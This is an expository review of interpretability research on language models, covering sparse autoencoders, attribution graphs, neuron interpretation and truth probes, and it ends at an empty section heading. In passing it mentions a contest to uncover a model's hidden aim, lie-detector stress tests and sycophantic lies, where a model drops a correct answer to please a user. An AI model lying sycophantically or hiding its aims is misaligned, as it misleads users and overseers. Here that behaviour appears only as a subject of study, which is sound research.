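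In *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023), Anthropic split the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features, for things such as DNA sequences and legal language. Artificially switching a feature on changed the model's behavior in predictable ways, and different models had largely the same features. The number of features was adjustable, with a small set giving a coarse view of the model and a large set a finer one. This is convenient, but it makes it doubtful that there is one correct list of a model's concepts.

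In 2024 the company applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in public use, and extracted millions of features. According to a summary in the forum thread *i am the golden gate bridge*, the features responded to the same concept across languages and in both text and images. Features with related meanings also lay close together. For example, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge was near other San Francisco features.

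These studies showed that activations can be read in principle, but not how much of an activation the features capture. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, reported that when researchers replace the original activation with the one rebuilt from the features, the model's predictions usually get as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. One autoencoder at one layer does this much damage, and tracing a computation requires many. Bushnaq thought people outside the field had missed this because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small.

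Researchers can also find features that aren't there. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" brain regions using the standard analysis of the time. The analysis made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns of the same problem in AI, because sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A feature that looks meaningful is therefore weak evidence until someone has compared it with what the same method finds in an untrained network, or shown that changing it changes the output as predicted.

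In 2025, sparse autoencoders also did worse than much simpler methods on practical tasks. For the benchmark *AxBench*, Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues tried to steer two open Google models toward chosen concepts, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. A simple method also worked better than sparse autoencoders for detecting a concept. It takes the average activation on texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average on texts that don't, and uses the result as a direction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that ordinary probes recognized harmful requests better than probes built on autoencoder features when the requests differed from those the probes were trained on, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

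The simple methods had an advantage in these comparisons because the researchers already knew which concept they wanted and had labeled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders may still be useful for finding something nobody has thought to look for, and researchers have used them that way in a contest to uncover a model's hidden aim. But the 2025 results favor a probe for checking whether a model represents a particular claim as true, since the concept is known in advance.

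### From features to causes

A feature list shows what is present in an activation. To find out what the model uses, Anthropic developed attribution graphs, which trace how features cause one another and, eventually, the output. In a well-known example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

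The researchers replace the feed-forward parts of the model with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding its own input it reads what goes into a feed-forward part and reproduces what comes out. They also fix the attention pattern, meaning which tokens the model looks back at, as it was in the original run. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is then a simple product:

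effect = score of the earlier feature × (its writing direction · the later feature's reading direction)

If a "Texas" feature has a score of 2 and the dot product is 0.6, it contributes 1.2 to the later feature. The researchers draw an arrow for each effect, remove the weak ones and group similar features. In this case the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. As a check, they swapped the Texas features for California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had worked out the state and used it to reach the answer, without writing it down.

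This is much better evidence than a list of features, but the researchers judged that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Some of the influence runs through "error" terms, which stand for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. Because the method takes the attention pattern as given, it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. nuppal has tried to fill that gap in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with separate transcoders for the attention parts. About 10 to 20 features are active in these transcoders at each token. Anthropic has moved its focus from complete explanations toward nearer-term safety work, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

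### The return to neurons

All of these methods assume that the network's own parts are too tangled to study directly. In October 2026, Cammarata argued that this assumption had been a mistake. The first evidence came from InceptionV1, whose last layer had seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In versions of the model that differed in size by a factor of up to 300, the smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of mixing more unrelated concepts, as superposition predicts they should. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata now interprets the neuron that responded to cats and cars as detecting a V shape common to both.

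For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative activations, so the audit counted the two signs, or "poles", separately. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. On this account, many neurons that seem to mix meanings began with one and extended to others. One began by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

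Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses to include. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to steam engines. People can easily find a link between two meanings after the fact, so a fairer test is whether a description of a neuron predicts how that neuron will respond to new text.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran such tests on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text, and a neuron for Colorado, for example, will rarely fire on a random passage. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its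 strong activations with values guessed from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. They also found that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied raised Qwen's prediction error by only 2.9%. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

One reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* by the forum author inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The Goodfire model also looks less sparse when every block is counted. It is a "mixture of experts", in which a router sends each token to a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks, and the 92.2% figure left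 out a block that is always on. With that block included and all neurons ranked together, the model needed 12% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. These results don't refute the claim that single neurons are understandable, but 286,000 of them are still a lot to interpret for one token. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% estimate.

Support came from Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers working with Anthropic. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector, and a lens can turn that vector into a list of words. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel and for one about a password-cracking tool. These seemingly unrelated inputs share a name, because the tool is called John the Ripper,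 and the neuron adds "John" both times. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because it measures something else. A lens will also miss a contribution that no word expresses.

Researchers also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that their meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers, despite the earlier evidence that the coding changes between layers.

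Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that descriptions in terms of neurons can be as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and had traced circuits through neurons directly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. Those neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

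On the other side, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons in AlexNet, an image model from 2012, gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata blames old network designs for messy neurons, and AlexNet's design is even older than InceptionV1's, so this result is weak evidence against the claim about current models. A more serious gap is that outsiders can't run these tests on the leading closed models, whose designs are secret, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

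A network could have clean neurons and still use superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons of the feed-forward parts. Linsefors argues that packing concepts together everywhere would create too much interference, and that the stream has the greater need for compression. This is plausible given the sizes involved. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, all writing to a stream of 4,096 numbers. If Linsefors is right, researchers may be able to read neurons one by one but still need directions, probes or dictionaries for the stream, where most attempts to read beliefs take place.

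The activations of single neurons no longer seem very hard to interpret, at least when the neurons fire strongly in open models. The whole computation behind most answers is still very hard to interpret.

### "Bridge" and "red"

Even a complete and correct list of the concepts in an activation would not show which concepts go together. "The bridge is red and the car is blue" and "the bridge is blue and the car is red" would both give the list bridge, red, car and blue. Adding up the concepts' directions doesn't help, because a sum is the same in any order. Yet many researchers think models combine concepts by addition, an idea Chris Olah calls "composition as addition" (quoted in Hewitt, 2026, *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*).

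To answer correctly what color the bridge is in a text about a red bridge and a blue car, a model must keep track of which color goes with which object. It could have a separate feature for "red bridge", but covering 1,000 objects in 100 colors this way would take 100,000 features, and including size or age would take even more. It could also keep the pairs apart by position, with attention carrying "bridge" to the token "red" and "car" to the token "blue". Or it could mark the members of a pair in some way that a list of concepts leaves out. Researchers have built "propositional probes" to recover such pairings.

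Hewitt's experiments give another reason not to treat an activation as a simple sum. He trained a single steering vector that made a model do four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each produced one task, but whose sum produced a third, unrelated one. These results show that a direction can mean different things at different strengths, so a successful steering experiment at one strength doesn't establish what the direction represents. But Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, and a model's ordinary directions may not.

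An attribution graph draws arrows between features, but an arrow from "bridge" to "red" means only that the "bridge" feature increased the activation of the "red" feature. That effect could come from a statement in the text that the bridge is red, a question about whether it is red, or the model's association of the Golden Gate Bridge with the color.

Facts the model has learned raise the same difficulty. The neuron that adds "John" also fires for a password cracker, so it does not represent the claim that John wrote the fourth Gospel. If the model represents that claim at all, it does so in the connections that lead from the question to that neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. Researchers can thus read many of the concepts a model uses to recall a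 fact. But the same concepts could lead to "John" whether the model takes the attribution to be true or is only repeating the traditional answer, which many scholars doubt.

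## Classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones

Researchers can also collect sentences they know to be true or false, run a model on them, and train a classifier to separate the two groups using the model's activations. They call this classifier a truth probe. It classifies a whole sentence, such as "John wrote the fourth Gospel", as true or false, rather than producing a list of concepts. Since the first probes appeared, researchers have disputed whether these classifications reflect what the model itself believes.

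### How to make a truth probe

A researcher collects hundreds or thousands of statements labeled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan". She runs the model on each statement and saves the residual stream at one layer, usually at the last token, because only that token has received information from the whole sentence. She then trains a probe on the saved activations and labels, but not the text, to find a direction along which true statements score higher than false ones.

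The simplest way is to subtract one average from another, as in the AxBench comparison. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the researcher has six statements:

true: (2, −1), (3, 0), (4, 1)

false: (−1, −1), (0, 0), (1, 1)

The activations of the true statements average (3, 0) and those of the false ones (0, 0), so the direction is (3, 0) − (0, 0) = (3, 0). Its dot products with the true statements are 6, 9 and 12, and with the false ones −3, 0 and 3. A natural cut-off is 4.5, the score of the point halfway between the averages, (1.5, 0). A new statement with the activation (3, −1) scores 9, so the probe labels it true. This method needs little data. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) computes a similar direction, for correct answers, from fifty labeled examples.

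The usual alternative is logistic regression, which searches for the weights w and offset b that make the following probabilities match the labels as closely as possible:

probability of "true" = σ(w · activation + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. On the six statements above, logistic regression would find a different direction from the difference of means. Suppose the statements in each group vary in how formal they are, and formality moves both numbers in the activation by the same amount. A very formal false statement might then have the activation (2, 2). It scores 6 on the difference of means and is classified as true. Logistic regression finds a direction like (1, −1), which cancels out formality, so every true statement scores 3 and every false one, including the new one, scores 0.

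The logistic direction is the better classifier here, but it is a worse description of how the activations represent truth. Changing a false statement into a true one of the same formality adds (3, 0). Moving along the logistic direction far enough to change its score by the same amount adds (1.5, −1.5), which also makes the statement less formal. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used this argument to recommend the difference of means for interventions. Logistic regression is usually more accurate if the goal is only to classify statements. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that logistic regression and a similar linear method were the most accurate of four kinds of probe, while the difference of means did reasonably well and a small neural network did worse.

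Researchers have to test a probe on statements it was not trained on. This is because a linear probe can almost always separate a thousand training statements perfectly when each activation has 4,096 numbers, even if the labels are random. Testing on a different topic is stricter, since a probe trained on statements about cities may have learned a pattern that only holds for cities.

### Early probes and the word "not"

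Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used this stricter test. They assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network on the activations from statements on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, both open models from Meta, compared with 50% for guessing.

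The probe did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written. With the ordinary cut-off of 0.5, its accuracy was at best 64%, and it labeled too many sentences as true. Raising the cut-off to about 0.88 brought accuracy up to 71%. The probe was better at ranking these sentences than at labeling them, and finding the right cut-off required labeled examples of sentences written by OPT.

Levinstein and Herrmann, the philosophers who later proposed the four conditions for belief-like states, reported a more damaging result in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They rebuilt the probes on a larger model, LLaMA 30B. Probes trained on other topics were 83% accurate on scientific facts, but accuracy fell to 41%, worse than guessing, when the statements were negated, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". New probes trained on all the original statements plus 550 labeled negations about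 companies were still only 53% to 60% accurate on the negated facts, depending on the layer. The probes had evidently learned some property that goes along with truth in plain sentences but not in sentences containing "not".

Levinstein and Herrmann also warned against reading a probe's probabilities as the model's degrees of belief. They imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster makes excellent predictions by reversing everything the uncle says, but those predictions are not the uncle's beliefs. Training adjusts a probe to be accurate, so it will use any information in the activations that helps, whether or not the model uses that information in the same way.

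### Searching without labels

A more basic drawback of labels is that researchers can only label what they know, while a probe would be most useful where they don't know the answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by relying on logic. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". Exactly one of them is right, so the method looks for a direction in the model's activations that marks one text as true and the other as false.

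The two activations differ most obviously in that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts. A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training makes the sum of two losses as small as possible:

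consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the confidence loss penalizes the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Neither loss depends on the correct answer. The finished probe sorts questions into two groups without indicating which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment was more accurate, so the accuracy cannot fall below 50%.

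Averaged over ten datasets and five models, contrast-consistent search was 71.2% accurate, compared with 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels and 67.2% for the models' own answers. When a prompt full of wrong answers led one model, UnifiedQA, to make more mistakes, contrast-consistent search stayed accurate. But it was only about 62% accurate on GPT-J, the one model built like today's chatbots.

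The method assumes that few properties besides truth behave this way under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every other question. The two probabilities would always add up to one, and one of them would always be zero, so both losses would be zero. The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe could compute this property from the activations. But because the losses don't favor truth over the alternatives, the search may end up with whatever is most prominent in the activations.

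Farquhar and colleagues showed this happening in experiments. They took prompts about whether film reviews were positive and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end. On Chinchilla, a model from Google DeepMind, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes detected perfectly which word was there. In a less artificial version, the researchers added to the prompt that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. (They may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer at the end, as the researchers acknowledge.) In another, Alice disliked capitalism and always gave wrong answers about companies. Nearly half the probes predicted Alice's wrong answers, although the prompt included no opinion on the text in question.

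Labeled probes worked well in all these experiments, so the information about the reviews was still in the activations. The logic seems to have contributed little to the original success, because similar predictions came from a standard statistical method that finds the direction of greatest variation and has no rule about negation.

Levinstein and Herrmann had similar trouble when they tried contrast-consistent search on simple statements and their negations. Losses were low, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one, so it was mostly detecting the negation that the subtraction step should have hidden. Adding more logical constraints would not solve the problem, because the probabilities for rivals such as "true and commonly believed" also add up to one. The output also cannot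 be a degree of belief, because changing a probe's outputs from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01 reduces the loss from 0.16 to 0.0001, however unsure the model is.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a better way of removing prominent distractions before the search. This should help with the banana and shed examples, but it is less clear that it could help with the Alice example, because a character's opinions are as consistent under negation as the facts are.

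### Why probes fail on negation

Marks and Tegmark went back to using labels but chose their statements more carefully. They trained probes on Llama 2 models of three sizes, using short, uncontroversial sentences from fixed templates, including negated versions. In the larger models, a probe trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts was over 95% accurate at classifying statements about what Spanish words mean in English. The two kinds of statement have little in common except that they can be true or false. Probes generalized better in larger models and when the training data included both statements and their opposites.

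In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi tested probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. For simple statements about which country a city is in, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 of 32 onward. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. This is much worse than guessing, because it means the probes ranked almost every false negated statement above almost every true one. In the middle layers, probes trained without negations classified negated statements well.

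A model of the activations that Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 explains how a probe can be exactly backwards. It has two directions, a general one, G, and one that depends on polarity, P:

activation = average + truth × G + truth × polarity × P

Truth is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and polarity is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. Among plain statements, true and false ones differ by 2(G + P), so a difference-of-means probe trained on them finds the direction G + P. Among negated statements, the difference is 2(G − P). The probe's score for that difference is proportional to

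(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

If P is longer than G, the result is negative and the probe systematically misclassifies negated statements. If they are equally long, it does no better than chance, and if G is longer, it works. The measurements by Poulis and colleagues fit this pattern. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 0.38 of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer Bürger's group had studied, each explained about 0.33. In later layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity direction.

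A plausible interpretation is that the early layers represent something like "Paris and France go together", which makes a plain sentence true and a negated one false, and that later layers combine this with the "not". Choosing too early a layer can't fully explain the 2023 failures, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann used activations from the last few layers of LLaMA 30B. The models have probably also changed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation, and in *Social Priors* (2026) a general truth direction in Qwen3-32B has an AUROC of 1.0 on both plain and negated statements.

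### Where truth directions stop working

Probes quickly get worse as statements become more complex than simple facts. Poulis and colleagues tested progressively harder statements. Probes trained on single facts still worked when a sentence joined two facts with "and", but mostly failed on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". On these five-city sentences, a probe trained on the same sentences had an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on a two-city version had 0.57. The failures began at three cities, probably because with two the model can compare a pair of facts instead of counting.

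Results for arithmetic were similar. Probes could distinguish correct sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", from incorrect ones, but only in later layers, and they got worse with each additional operation. Probes trained on two-operation sums stayed below 0.65 on sums with three operations.

This may reflect the model's limits more than the probe's. An 8-billion-parameter model may not have worked out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) by the time it reaches the final period, so there would be no verdict to read. A chatbot would normally write out the steps first. The experiment can't settle this because it didn't compare the probe's readings with the model's answers. It also tested only small models and read only the last token, and its harder statements were longer.

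The wording of the prompt mattered too. The researchers gave the model statements either alone or preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular in many layers, and probes trained on bare statements failed at some layers when the question was added. But the question also made the representation of truth more uniform across subjects. With it, a probe trained on two-operation arithmetic classified simple facts with an average AUROC of 0.96; without it, the probe did poorly. Nothing in a bare statement calls for a judgment of whether it is true, so the question may prompt an evaluation that otherwise happens only in part. A change of format alone seems to matter less. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies a probe trained on raw text to statements in a chat format and finds that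 the cut-off shifts but the direction stays the same.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of truth instead of the difficulty. They trained probes on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, using facts, definitions, logical inferences, ethical judgments and claims about fiction, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". A probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others. But all the probes scored about 0.55, little better than chance, on sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its original answer to a science question because a user with a PhD preferred a different one.

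Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the types together, and it did well on all of them. A direction common to all the types therefore existed, but training on one type had failed to find it. This means the model doesn't necessarily represent these lies in a completely different way. Ying and colleagues suggest that a model has many truth directions at once, from very general to very specific, and that a probe trained on narrow data picks up a mixture of them.

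They could predict almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98) from the following measure of similarity between its direction, w_A, and the direction of a probe trained on the new data, w_B:

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the test activations vary together. The ordinary angle between the directions was a much poorer predictor (R² = 0.56). Activations in this model have 8,192 numbers but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions, so two probes can point in very different directions and still give nearly the same scores. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so its success is less surprising. The claim that rewording a prompt makes truth directions "perpendicular" rests on ordinary angles, which is a reason for caution about it. The failures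 to transfer are better evidence of rewording's effect.

Steering the model by pushing its activations along a direction specific to one type of truth made it more confident in correct answers, but pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse. Herrmann and Levinstein wanted a belief-like state to be both uniform across subjects and used by the model. The general direction was the most uniform, but this experiment showed no sign that the model used it.

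All these studies test whether a probe transfers. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations still separate true from false when the text looks unfamiliar. They added typos to statements, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, then trained new probes on the altered text. If the activations still separated true from false, the new probes should have detected it. On simple statements, the probes' AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the text became less probable according to the model. The same pattern appeared in all four model families tested, even for exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Larger versions of Llama were no more robust. Automatic alterations can garble a sentence, which may account for part of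 the drop, but probably not all of it.

Using only two classes may also be a problem, because a two-way probe has to place every sentence somewhere on its scale, including sentences about things absent from the model's training data. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) lists three flawed assumptions behind existing probes and proposes a probe with more than two classes.

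### What else a probe could be reading

A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting something other than truth. Researchers can test each alternative explanation using examples for which it predicts different results than truth detection would.

| What the probe may have picked up | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Plausible wording | Sentences that are true but improbable, or false but probable |
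| Common opinion | Misconceptions, or beliefs that were widespread in the past |
| What the text is expected to assert | Prompts that call for false statements |
| The probe's own learning | Meaningless labels, or activations from a different network |
| The model's own judgment | Statements about which the model is wrong |

The best-tested rival explanation is that probes detect *plausible wording* rather than truth. In Marks and Tegmark's plain statements about cities, the probability Llama 2 70B gave to a sentence correlated strongly with its truth (r = 0.85). In the negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that was neither true nor false, labeled only by whether its last token was likely. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where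 true sentences tend to be improbable. A probe that works on both plain and negated statements must therefore be detecting something more than plausibility.

Marks and Tegmark also intervened on the activations of Llama 2 13B, with less decisive results. They tried to make the model label false statements "TRUE" and true ones "FALSE", and scored the effect from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete switch. Shifting activations along a difference-of-means direction from the city statements and their negations scored 0.85 on the false statements and 0.97 on the true ones, against 0.33 and 0.52 for logistic regression. So the model uses something along that direction when it labels statements. But the difference of means for likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, although it was a bad classifier of truth. Marks and Tegmark think this may be because truth and probability were almost perfectly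 correlated in the sentences they used for the test. As in Hewitt's experiments, successful steering didn't establish what the direction represented.

They concede that statements this simple can't separate truth from common opinion. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* makes some progress by using the views of past eras. A probe trained to separate what people of an era believed from what they considered false was almost perpendicular to the truth probe. Truth probes therefore probably don't detect endorsement by just anyone, though they could still be detecting present-day expert opinion.

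To separate truth from what the text is expected to assert, Ying and colleagues put "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" before each statement and counted the true statements as lies, because those broke the instruction. With these labels, a probe that tracked only the facts would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked only what the prompt asked for would have an AUROC near 1. Their probes did little better than chance, which suggests that the readings depended on both or that the instruction disrupted them. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites related evidence from dialogues between two models, in which one model's assertion can shift the other's internal reading of whether a claim is true.

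If a probe's training data never separate the truth from the answer a model is instructed to give, testing on more data of the same kind won't show which one the probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a case in which the instructed answer was always the opposite of the truth, so a probe could learn either one and pass every ordinary test. Training on varied contexts, where the two were not always opposites, recovered the truth with an AUROC of 1.000. A harder version of the problem is whether probes still work when a model plays a character. To test this, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) first establishes a "default belief" that the model states consistently when it has no reason to lie.

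Researchers usually check for *the probe's own learning* with a control task, in which they train the same probe on labels that have nothing to do with truth. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled their labels, accuracy on the training data fell from 86.4% to 62.5%, so the probe could memorize a little, but not enough to explain its results. They also trained an identical classifier on vectors from BERT, an older language model, and its accuracy on new topics was only 54%. It should have done better if the classifier had been working out the truth for itself from any reasonable encoding of the words. A difference of means is even less open to this concern because it involves almost no learning.

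A probe that tracks *the model's own judgment* rather than the truth would help researchers find a model's beliefs. The two match on the settled facts used for training, so they can be told apart only where the model is mistaken. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to models' own answers. The probes' readings did not always match whether an answer was correct, but they helped predict whether the model would retract it.

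## Internal readings compared with what models say and do

If a model's answers reveal its beliefs, there is little need to read them from its activations. Researchers therefore have to compare probes with the model's output, which can mean its one written answer, the probabilities it gives to all possible answers, or its responses to many questions about the same matter. A probe that reveals more than the written answer may still add little to what the probabilities and the responses to many questions reveal.

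### Economic facts that models do not write down

Some of the best evidence that activations contain more information than a model's answers comes from economic statistics. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) gave open language models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They compared the number the language model wrote next with an estimate that a linear model made from the activation at the sentence's last token. The linear model works like a linear probe but predicts a quantity instead of a class. The data covered 3,142 US counties, nearly 2,000 listed US companies, and regions of the EU, the UK and Germany. The researchers tested the linear model on counties in states that were not in its training data.

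For common statistics such as population and unemployment, the numbers that Llama 3 8B wrote were at least as accurate as those from a linear model trained on its activations. For less common ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the linear model ranked the counties much more accurately. Llama wrote the exact population of many large counties, but for other statistics it often repeated the same few values. A few dozen labeled examples were usually enough to train the linear model. The linear model also did better than the written answers of a reasoning model, which could work through the problem before answering.

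The paper's subtitle is "LLMs know more than they say". The results show that the information is present in the activations, but it is less clear that the language model knows it. The linear model learned from true figures for other counties, which Llama did not have when it wrote its answers. Suppose the activations represent how rural a county is, and rural counties have more overdue mortgages. The linear model could learn that connection from the true figures and rank the counties well, even if Llama had never made it. A good ranking would then not show that Llama knew which counties had more overdue mortgages. Buckmann and colleagues partly answer this objection with a method that needs no true figures for the statistic being estimated. It learns from other statistics and uses the language model's own written answers as rough labels, and it still improved the estimates.

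### Harder comparisons

How much activations seem to reveal depends on what researchers compare them with. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used fifty labeled questions to find a direction in the models' activations for correct answers, then picked the candidate answer that scored highest along it. On a set of school science questions, this raised accuracy from 41.0% to 61.1% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and from 44.4% to 66.5% for Gemma 2 2B. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, accuracy rose by 38.1 to 51.8 percentage points across five models.

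The baseline scored each candidate answer separately, by the probability the model gave to its words, so a correct answer in unusual words can score lower than a wrong answer in common ones. If the model saw all the options together and picked a letter, the wording would matter much less, and the direction's advantage over the baseline might be smaller.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, used a much fuller baseline. They trained a detector of wrong answers on nearly everything an outsider could observe: the answer, its format, its text, the prompt, the probabilities of the words, and how well repeated answers agreed. They then measured what activations added:

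gain = AUROC with output and activations − AUROC with output only

The study used two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model had to recall the catalog number of an attack technique or a software weakness, and a response counted as wrong if it contained a number that did not exist. In the other, the model answered multiple-choice questions.

| Task | Model | Output only | Activations only | Both | Gain |
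|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalog numbers | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Catalog numbers | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains were larger than chance would explain. They were tiny for catalog numbers, where a detector can do well just by learning which numbers are real and an AUROC near 0.99 leaves almost no room to improve. The gains are more alike as a share of the remaining distance to an AUROC of 1, at about 14% for both models on catalog numbers, and 16% and 24% on multiple choice.

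The largest gain also depended on an incomplete baseline. Llama tended to explain its choices, and when Li and colleagues added those explanations to the output detector's input, the gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. Activations did hold extra information, since a detector using only activations beat the original output detector on multiple-choice questions. But every detector here was trained on labeled mistakes, so its success doesn't show that the model believed its answer was wrong.

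### Whether models represent their own mistakes

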